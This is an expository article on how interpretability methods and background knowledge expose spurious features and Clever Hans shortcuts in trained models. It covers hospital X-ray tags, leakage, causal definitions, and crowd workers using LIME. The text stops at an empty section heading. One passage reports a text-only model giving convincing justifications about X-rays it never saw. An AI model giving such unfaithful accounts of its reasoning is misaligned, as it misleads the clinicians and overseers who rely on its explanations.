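# Using interpretability and background knowledge to detect spurious features in trained models

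## Why a model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons

The Clever Hans effect occurs when a machine learning model reaches right answers by using something irrelevant to the question, called a *spurious feature* or *shortcut*. A *feature* here is any property of the input, or of the model's internal state, that the model uses to reach its output. A spurious feature predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper connection to the phenomenon, though researchers dispute what "proper" requires. Interpretability research develops methods for showing people which features a model uses. People can then use *background knowledge*, meaning whatever they know about the subject apart from the dataset, to judge whether those features should determine the answer.

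Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had apparently taught him to add, spell, use the calendar and tell musical notes apart. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. Hans also answered strangers' questions while von Osten was away, which made a secret code between the two unlikely.

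*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), first published in German in 1907, describes the tests that settled the matter that autumn. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. With number cards, Hans tapped correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody present did. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders, and Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. People bent forward very slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up a tiny amount when the taps reached the number they expected, which stopped him. Pfungst could now get any number he liked. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

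Thousands of people had watched Hans answer new questions. This didn't reveal how he did it, because nearly every question was asked by someone who knew the answer and leaned forward to watch his hoof.

### Two senses of overfitting

Developers of machine-learning models split their data at random, train the model on one part (the training set), and usually score it by its accuracy on the rest, called *held-out accuracy*. This score catches *overfitting* in the narrow sense, where a model has fitted accidental patterns in its particular training sample. For example, a model that had only memorised a thousand X-rays would classify those perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones.

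In a wider sense, a model overfits when it fits regularities peculiar to the dataset's source, such as one hospital or one make of camera. Held-out data from the same source contain the same regularities, so accuracy falls only when the source changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with that layout but was reduced to guessing when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, so the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows what stars and moons are.

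Suppose half of hospital A's X-rays show a disease, and a small tag appears on 90% of the diseased X-rays and 10% of the healthy ones, perhaps because the ward with the sickest patients uses its own marker. A model that ignores the lungs and predicts disease only when the tag is present would still score 90% on held-out X-rays from this hospital. Out of 100 diseased and 100 healthy X-rays, it would correctly classify the 90 diseased ones with the tag and the 90 healthy ones without it.

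At hospital B the tag has nothing to do with disease. If a share *t* of the X-rays carry it in both groups, the model is right on *t* of the diseased and 1 − *t* of the healthy, and its accuracy is

½*t* + ½(1 − *t*) = ½

whatever *t* may be. The model scores 50% even if hospital B uses no tags at all. Now add a second model that does examine the lungs and is right 80% of the time at either hospital. A developer who goes by held-out accuracy at hospital A will choose the model that relies on the tag.

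Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) deliberately produced the same pattern in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added cues, such as a coloured square in the corner, that correlated with the right answer to varying degrees. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same correlation and fell on images where the cue was random.

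X-rays from real hospitals can contain something very like the tag. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on the Indiana ones. The hospital was a strong clue because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify either hospital more than 99.9% of the time, partly from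 a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the picture. Removing the token would not have been enough, since the hospital could be identified from most regions of an image.

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the model predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That seems too strong. On X-rays from one hospital at a time, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, the same network still reached 0.805 and 0.733, and in Indiana it scored higher than the networks trained on a single hospital. Zech and colleagues provided better evidence for a shortcut by resampling the data to control how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the pneumonia cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana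 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are rough, but the score at the training hospitals rose while the Indiana score, if anything, fell. Zech and colleagues explicitly distinguished this from overfitting in the traditional sense, since all their figures come from held-out images.

Testing a model at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut, either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Such a model might do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

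Newer models can also pass tests for the wrong reasons. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image-reading models of the time and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in six sets of medical image questions. They caution that success without the images does not show that models never use them.

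The same problem occurs with sound recordings. Earlier researchers had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings, and Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, tried the same thing on five other clinical speech datasets. Models often performed as well on the silence as on the full recordings, or better, but on one set of Parkinson's recordings they performed clearly worse on silence from the unprocessed audio.

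### Kinds of explanation

Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish the model that relies on the tag from the one that relies on the lungs, so people examine what the model uses. In this field, an *explanation* is the output of a method for identifying which features, concepts or training examples a model relied on. These methods differ considerably in what they show and in what the person using them has to supply.

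*Feature attribution* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron's share is divided among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is distributed across the pixels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, applied this method to a model that sorts smiling faces from unsmiling ones. The photographs carried a watermark, usually bolder on the smiling faces. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark, and in some pictures they barely highlighted the mouth.

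*Concept activation* requires a person to think of the feature first. To find out whether a model uses the hospital tag, a researcher collects X-rays with and without the tag, records the model's internal activity *a* on each, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction at right angles to that boundary, *v*, represents the concept "tag". The researcher then computes ∇*f*(*a*) · *v*, which measures how much the model's "disease" score *f* changes with a small step in that direction. The best-known version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), gives the share of a class's images for which the step raises the score.

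*Ranking of training examples* orders the training examples by their influence on a single prediction. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used influence functions for this, which estimate how the model's error on that case would change if an example had counted for more or less in training. Suppose the model labels a healthy, tagged X-ray as diseased. If the top-ranked training images show all sorts of lungs but always a tag, that strongly suggests the model relied on the tag.

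A *counterfactual* is a copy of the input with a minimal change that flips the model's answer. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) discusses a classifier of blond and non-blond hair. Its training photographs included few blond men, so it learned to use whether a face was male or female as a shortcut. If making a face more masculine without changing the hair flips the answer from "blond" to "non-blond", the edit makes that shortcut visible. In text, the edit may be a single word, such as replacing "she" with "he" in a job application.

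Researchers use *sparse autoencoders*, mostly on language models, to study a model's internal activity. That activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number seldom corresponds to one recognisable thing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at once. People then collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those inputs share, though the name is a guess and can be wrong. If a feature in the X-ray model were active only on images with the tag, they would name it "hospital tag".

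### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two virtues that researchers had often run together. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find it, which depends largely on how well it agrees with what they already believe. For an observer who expects a model to go by the lungs, a heatmap can combine the two in four ways:

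| | Heatmap marks the lungs | Heatmap marks the tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the lungs** | Faithful and plausible | Neither: a false alarm |
| **Model uses the tag** | Plausible but unfaithful: the shortcut stays hidden | Faithful but implausible: the shortcut comes to light |

The observer sees only the heatmap, so they know the column but not the row. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also regarded faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies.

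They feared hidden shortcuts most, and their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. Von Osten was in a similar position. He believed that Hans heard the questioner's inner speech, and his experiments seemed to confirm it. When he blocked the sound, 95% of the answers were wrong, and when he let it through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the sound blocked too. In *Mirage*, the explanations were certainly unfaithful, because the text-only model of Asadi and colleagues was justifying its answers about X-rays it had never received. Some of its justifications were indistinguishable from human-written ones.

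Developers can make this problem worse by training a model to produce sensible-looking explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues tried methods that push a model's heatmap onto the object in the picture, and these mostly improved how the heatmaps looked. The share of the heatmap on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy with the spurious cue randomised rose by at most 1.6 points.

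An explanation can also be faithful but useless because no one can read it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers two networks, one that describes a model's internal activity in words and one that reconstructs the activity from those words. The networks could settle on a code that preserves all the information but that no human can read. A person can judge a feature only if it is *readable*, meaning that the person can recognise it as a word, an image region or a named concept.

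### The two-step inference

A person can catch a spurious feature when an explanation indicates that the model uses a feature that, given their background knowledge, should not matter. They conclude that the model has learned a pattern particular to the dataset rather than the phenomenon the data was meant to represent.

The first step fails if the explanation is unfaithful or the person misreads it. Researchers have no agreed way to rule this out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because conclusions about the same kind of explanation can vary between tasks and models.

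The second step fails if the person's knowledge is mistaken or runs out. Almost anyone can spot the problem when a heatmap for a wolf classifier highlights the snow. But Adebayo and colleagues hold that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise, and one of the speech datasets may show why. It contains recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. When Jouaiti and Ma applied feature attribution to their classifier, the most important features had to do with loudness. They considered loudness a plausible shortcut because it depends on microphone placement and recording level. Their results gave this some support. With the same set of acoustic features, the classifier scored 0.90 (out of 1) on the silent parts and 0.82 on the full recordings, though the dataset has only fifteen speakers. Yet dysarthria also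 affects how loudly people speak, as their paper mentions, so a neurologist might keep a feature that a sound engineer might well reject.

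## What makes a feature legitimate

A feature is *legitimate* if the model ought to use it, given the model's task and purpose. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't settle whether loudness is a legitimate feature for detecting dysarthria, because loudness would still predict the answer in those recordings.

### Goodman's "grue"

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument that observations alone cannot decide between rival patterns. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. People conclude that all emeralds are green, including those still in the ground. Goodman then introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before that date.

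Every emerald examined so far is green and was examined before 2100, so it is also grue. These emeralds therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ about emeralds first examined after 2100, which should be green under the first and blue under the second. No observation before 2100 can separate them, so the reason for preferring "green" must come from something other than the observations.

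Goodman argued that whether a word seems artificial depends on which words a person starts with. "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the artificial word.

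The network that sorted stars from moons had the same problem, because shape and position picked out exactly the same training pictures. In real datasets, far more rules fit the training data. Suppose a model sees ten yes-or-no features, which can combine in 1,024 ways, and the training data cover 1,000 of these. A rule can output either yes or no for each of the remaining 24, so 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, fit the training data perfectly. For any one of the 24, half of those rules output yes and half output no. With realistic data the number of rules is infinite, as Bell and Wang (2026) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, and developers have only limited control over which one the model learns.

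Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*, a term's record of use in past predictions. People have made a huge number of predictions using "green" and other words for the same things, but none using "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman would keep the one whose terms are more entrenched. A new scientific term can gain some entrenchment from related older terms.

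One objection is that entrenchment depends on how people have talked, not on what emeralds are like. Under Goodman's rule, a community that had always made its predictions with "grue" would be justified in expecting blue emeralds. Goodman could accept this, because he thought people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. But the objection matters when judging a model's features. Doctors have a long record of diagnosing pneumonia from lungs and none of diagnosing it from metal tokens, which counts against the token. The same reasoning counts against every feature that is new to medicine, including real patterns that people cannot see.

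### Four standards

Machine-learning researchers call features spurious all the time without settling any of this. Bell and Wang analysed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts to find out what their authors meant. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, but only 12 of the papers (4%) relied on a causal definition. Far more of them appealed to one or more of four other standards. For each, it is easy to find a feature that passes it and fails another:

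| A model should use only features that... | Papers | Feature that passes | Standard it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| bear on the task (*relevance*) | 104 (36%) | The texture of an animal's fur, for naming the animal | Human-likeness: people rely more on shape |
| still predict on new data (*generalisability*) | 126 (44%) | Mentions of minority groups, for detecting abusive posts | Harmfulness: innocent posts get flagged |
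| a person would use (*human-likeness*) | 53 (18%) | An applicant's sex, for ranking CVs as a biased recruiter would | Harmfulness: women lose interviews |
| do no social or ethical harm (*harmfulness*) | 80 (28%) | Grass in the background, for recognising a cow | Relevance: the grass is not part of the cow |

The abusive posts are probably the hardest case. Minority groups receive a lot of abuse online, so the correlation between mentions of these groups and abuse is real and stable. But a detector that relies on it will treat neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as signs of abuse and remove posts by the people it was supposed to protect.

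The metal token in the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied fails all four standards. It has nothing to do with the lungs, other hospitals place it differently, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis based on it could hurt someone. Researchers tend to explain spurious features with examples like this one, which make judging a feature's legitimacy look easier than it often is.

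Each standard also requires whoever applies it to make a choice. Relevance depends on how someone defines the task. For example, one picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows an angler holding up a fish, and its only label is "tench". Only the fish is relevant to that label, though the photographer was presumably interested in the angler too. Generalisability depends on which changes a feature is expected to withstand, since any correlation would break under some change. A photograph classifier that works in another city, for instance, may not work on another continent. Researchers therefore have to choose which changes count, and Bell and Wang found that they rarely say which they have chosen.

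The human-likeness criterion depends on people seeing things in much the same way, but some well-known findings about visual perception differ substantially across societies. Developers of medical models also often want them to outperform doctors, which may require using features that doctors don't. To apply the harm criterion to an image generator, a developer has to decide whether pictures of nurses should reflect the fact that most nurses are women or avoid reinforcing that pattern.

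Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". This seems right about choosing a standard but too strong once someone has chosen one. If a developer names the hospitals where a model will run, whether the token predicts pneumonia there is a fact, and the developer can be wrong about it. Bell and Wang's percentages also depend on how they coded the papers. They developed the four categories on the first 65 papers and then applied them to the other 222, although they looked for papers that fit none of the categories.

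### Leakage

People who build models from records use the word "legitimate" in a narrower way. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define *leakage* as the introduction of information about the target, meaning the thing to be predicted, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". On its own this uses the word that it ought to explain. The usual way to make it precise is a condition about time, that a feature is legitimate only if the model's user will have it when the prediction is made. If the model predicts at time *T*, and the value of feature *x* becomes known at time *t*(*x*), the condition is

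*t*(*x*) ≤ *T*

The relevant time is when someone learns the value, which can be much later than the event it describes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* is about models that predict an outcome of a hospital stay, such as death, from the diagnostic codes for the same stay. The codes, which include one for brain death, describe illnesses the patient had in hospital, but staff finalise them only after discharge. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two research collections of hospital records, carry explicit warnings against using the codes to predict outcomes of the same stay.

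Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields and sorted the errors into eight types. Most are mistakes in how researchers divide or sample their data, such as leaving the same patient in both the training set and the test set. One type is "Model uses features that are not legitimate", and their example is a model that predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it. This type is also one of their three broad groups of errors, and the only one they don't divide into sub-categories, because judging whether a feature is legitimate "requires domain knowledge and can be highly problem specific". They ask researchers to state which features suit the task and to use their expertise to justify the choice.

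The blood-pressure example comes from *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, a letter to a medical journal by Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021). Another team had trained a model to predict who would develop high blood pressure within the next year, and it reached an AUC of 0.870. The team's article discussed predictors such as chronic diseases and mental illness, but an appendix ranked the features by importance. Five of the top six were common drugs for high blood pressure: lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan. This explanation of the model was already in print, but to see the problem, a reader had to know what the drugs were for and stop to think about it.

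These drugs don't clearly break the time condition, because a doctor may well know what a patient is taking when making the prediction. But a patient on lisinopril probably has high blood pressure already, even if it isn't in the record, so the model may be finding old cases instead of predicting new ones. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the information will either be missing for a new patient or be there and make the prediction trivial. The same feature would be very useful to a clerk who wants to find gaps in the records.

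Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues did not retrain that model without the drugs, so their letter gives reason to doubt the 0.870 but doesn't show how much of it came from leakage. They did run such a test on other data, with a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. Its AUC was 0.76 with mechanical ventilation as a feature, which usually starts after a patient enters intensive care, and 0.64 without it. They also argue that no statistical method can detect leakage, and that researchers need to explain how the predictors affect the outcome over time.

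Some features meet the time condition and are still suspect. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of antibiotics for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A doctor who suspects sepsis may start antibiotics before anyone records the diagnosis. A model can then predict sepsis from the prescription, but it would be alerting a doctor who already suspects sepsis.

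*Label leakage unmasked* describes a stranger case in autism screening. In two public datasets, a fixed rule computes each person's label, which models are trained to predict, from a questionnaire score, and the models receive the questionnaire answers as features. A clinic would certainly have those answers before it needed a prediction. But a model that uses them has only relearned the scoring rule, so its high accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything about autism.

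### Causal definitions

Many researchers hope to define spurious features more firmly in terms of causation. Under one such definition, a feature is spurious if its link to the label changes across *environments*, which are different sources of data such as hospitals or kinds of text. The hospital tag is therefore spurious, because it predicts disease at hospital A but not at hospital B. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) states the corresponding training principle that a model should learn only the relationships that hold in every training environment.

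To apply this definition, a person has to know which environments to compare. If every hospital in the data shares a treatment policy, a link that depends on that policy will look stable. This happens with the link between chest tubes and collapsed lungs, and when asthma appears to protect pneumonia patients because hospitals give asthmatics more intensive care.

A person also has to know which probability ought to stay the same. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it, at every hospital. With pneumonia as common as in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%), the chance that a patient with a shadow has it is

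(0.342 × 0.8) / (0.342 × 0.8 + 0.658 × 0.2) ≈ 68%

At the NIH, where the rate was 1.2%, the same calculation gives about 5%. The chance of disease given a shadow has changed greatly, so a careless use of the definition would throw out the feature that a radiologist looks for. The chance of a shadow given the disease stays constant, but someone would check that number only if they already knew that pneumonia causes shadows and not the reverse.

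Under the other causal definition, which is based on intervention, a feature *X* is spurious if changing it alone would not change the label *Y*. In symbols, P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the same for every value *x*, where "do" means that someone sets the feature rather than observing it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes tests built on this idea. The tester alters a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Such a test can show that the model departs from the analyst's belief, but it does not check whether that belief is correct.

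The two definitions sometimes conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, both of which follow the phases of the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious under the intervention definition. But the correlation holds month after month, and a model could use one to predict the other fairly well. Conversely, answers to the autism questionnaire pass the intervention test, because changing an answer can change the label, but researchers who study leakage reject them.

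Another difficulty is that the intervention definition can't be applied until someone decides what the label means. If an X-ray's label means the disease itself, a shadow in the image is spurious, because erasing it would not change whether the patient has the disease. But erasing the shadow may well change the label if the label means what a radiologist would conclude from the image, and in that case the shadow may be legitimate.

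### The dispute over single words

Researchers who study language models argued over these definitions in a particularly clear form. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed that if a task requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. With two possible labels, their condition is

P(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every word *x*ᵢ

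Gardner and colleagues apply this even to the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but competent readers know that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so they read the rest of the sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the word. They call it "a red herring" for someone who wants to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

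They also showed how easily people create such correlations. Imagine someone assembling a balanced set of reviews who, on coming across a negative one that contains "amazing", discards it with probability *r* and draws another. Among reviews with the word, positive and negative ones start out equally common, but only a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones survive. The proportion of positive reviews is then

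½ / (½ + ½(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.1 this is about 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it. In 100 reviews with the word, a proportion of 52.6% would be about half a standard error from an even split, which is indistinguishable from chance. In 10,000 reviews, it would be more than five standard errors away.

Gardner and colleagues ran this kind of test on SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Many words failed, including ordinary words like "for", "to" and "near". A model trained on the dataset had learned the correlations between these words and the labels. When the researchers gave it single words instead of sentences, words strongly associated with a label raised the probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points on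 average, compared with words that weren't. On a second dataset, the effect was only about 2 points.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied that this definition fails to distinguish between different kinds of correlation. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" could predict a positive review, "pizza" because reviewers like it. But some reviewers could easily dislike pizza, whereas hardly any would use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" also leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

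Eisenstein used a toy language to show that predicting the label and affecting it can come apart in both directions. Each sentence names a food, then has "was" or "wasn't", then an adjective. Only the last two parts determine the sentiment. If reviewers praise pizza 80% of the time, then "pizza" predicts praise, although replacing it would never change the label. Now suppose that these four sentences are equally common:

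- The pizza was delicious.
- The pizza wasn't delicious.
- The pizza was disappointing.
- The pizza wasn't disappointing.

If the last example counts as praise, half of the sentences with "delicious" are positive and half are negative, and the same is true of "wasn't". Neither word predicts sentiment on its own, so both meet Gardner and colleagues' condition, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. The condition also requires a perfect balance that real language almost never has, since people do not praise food by negation half the time. Nearly every word will therefore correlate with the label to some extent, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying the correlations that threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the task.

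The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Gardner and colleagues were designing tests of understanding and Eisenstein was concerned with models failing on new data. Eisenstein's definition is more useful for judging an explanation, since a rule that classifies both "amazing" and "pizza" as spurious doesn't help in deciding which to worry about.

Eisenstein admits that neither definition separates "wasn't" from "delicious". Much of the concern about shortcuts in language began with negation, because models had learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they saw a word like "not". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) handles such words with two quantities. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the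 feature to an example without that label would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it in combination with other words.

This makes an explanation that highlights "not" hard to judge. The model may be reacting to the word alone, which would be a bad sign, or it may be correctly working out what the "not" applies to, and a list of important words may look the same in both cases. Testing the model on new sentences doesn't fully settle the question. Joshi and colleagues tested a model for a related shortcut, which is to answer that one sentence implies another whenever the two share most of their words. On sentence pairs where that answer was wrong, the model was right 93.6% of the time when the pairs came from the same collection as its training data,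 but only 56.2% of the time when they came from a set built to expose the shortcut. However, the second set also used grammar that was rare in training, such as the passive voice, so the model may have failed because it didn't understand the sentences.

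## The case that common sense is enough

The most optimistic view of this kind of checking is that common sense is enough. Once an explanation makes a model's features readable, anyone who knows roughly what the task is can see that some of them are absurd. For example, people can tell without knowing any theology that the word "Posting" doesn't make a message atheist. A *lay check* is a judgement of this kind made by people with only common sense or brief instructions.

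The most convincing version of this view is that laypeople can reject some bad features, not that they can vouch for the rest. Many shortcuts come from how someone assembled the dataset, such as file headers, tags and backgrounds. These have nothing to do with the subject, so expertise in the subject adds little, but people do need a way to see the features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mention an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a text classifier's mistakes without noticing serious flaws in the data. They add that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same problem. In their own experiments, people with no expertise in machine learning found the flaws within minutes once they had explanations. The experiments are ten years old and used models far simpler than today's, but they remain the best-known evidence for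 lay checks.

### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a feature attribution method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It works on any classifier because it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The whole classifier may be too complicated to describe, so LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input.

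Suppose a classifier has labelled a message *x* as atheist. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message, each with some randomly chosen words deleted. It runs the classifier on every copy *z* and records the probability of atheism, *f*(*z*). It then fits a simple model *g*, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words that are still there. The best weights are those that minimise the total error

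Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. Copies that keep most of the message therefore have more influence. LIME limits *g* to a few words, ten or fewer in these experiments, so that a person can understand the result.

For example, suppose the message contains "Posting" and "church". The classifier gives a probability of atheism of 0.8 with both words present, 0.9 with only "Posting", 0.3 with only "church" and 0.4 with neither. Removing "Posting" always lowers the probability by 0.5, and removing "church" always raises it by 0.1. The weights are therefore +0.5 for "Posting" and −0.1 for "church", with a baseline of 0.4, and a reader can see that the prediction depends mostly on "Posting". For images, LIME greys out patches of similar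 pixels instead of deleting words.

Reading an explanation for every message would take too long, so a companion method, SP-LIME, picks a small set. It scores each word by its importance across all the messages, then repeatedly adds the message whose explanation contributes the highest total score from words not yet covered.

To test whether LIME was faithful, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. They also simulated users choosing between classifiers, but these users recognised every untrustworthy feature they saw. The common-sense view depends on whether real people can do this, so the experiments with people matter more.

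### Crowd workers and the newsgroup classifier

The main experiments used messages from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. A classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism got 94.0% of held-out messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier also picked up the names of people who posted often, so removing the headers would not have solved the problem.

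Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages about each subject to see how the classifier would do elsewhere. For comparison, they trained a cleaned version after removing many of the suspect features by hand:

| | Held-out messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Original classifier** | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| **Cleaned classifier** | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so very little of what the original classifier had learned carried over to them. That classifier still has higher held-out accuracy than the cleaned version.

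The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, with up to six words highlighted in each of six messages. The researchers tried four ways of producing the explanations and picking the messages, with 100 workers for each. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four, and did best when LIME produced the explanations and SP-LIME picked the messages. But this was easier than checking a real model, which usually has no cleaner version to compare it with.

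In a second experiment, workers saw only the original classifier and tried to improve it. Each looked at ten messages with ten highlighted words apiece and marked the words the classifier should stop using. Ten workers did this first, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each one. Five workers then repeated the task on each of the ten new classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250. A round took each worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work over the three rounds.

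Accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers didn't know the pages existed. The workers also agreed with one another surprisingly often. With SP-LIME, they removed about 200 words each on average, and 174 words were removed by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. This experiment is probably the best single piece of evidence for the common-sense view, because the workers judged words only by their meaning and accuracy improved on data from a different source.

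*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) reports a similar result on the same task with small neural networks. Each network had 30 internal features. Ten workers saw each feature as a word cloud, with the phrases that activated it most strongly in the largest type, and said which class, if any, the cloud suggested. If the majority didn't name the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers disabled it. They disabled about 14 of the 30 on average. The networks' F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Before this, many of the prominent words for atheism were names, such as Keith and Gregg.

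Workers also caught a subtler spurious feature in networks that sorted clothing reviews into positive and negative. It responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which were common in positive reviews because parents wrote that their children loved the product. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled this feature and a few others, and the networks then did somewhat better on reviews of music, restaurants and other products.

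The same procedure increased bias in networks trained to detect abusive posts. These networks had learned from their training data to treat harmless posts about women as abusive. Workers were instructed not to count gendered words as evidence either way, but many of the features they kept responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and also mention women. One person then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 out of 30 on average. That reduced most measures of the bias, with some loss of accuracy. The workers presumably knew that "terrible" should count and "girls" shouldn't, but they could only keep or reject whole features.

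### Wolves and huskies

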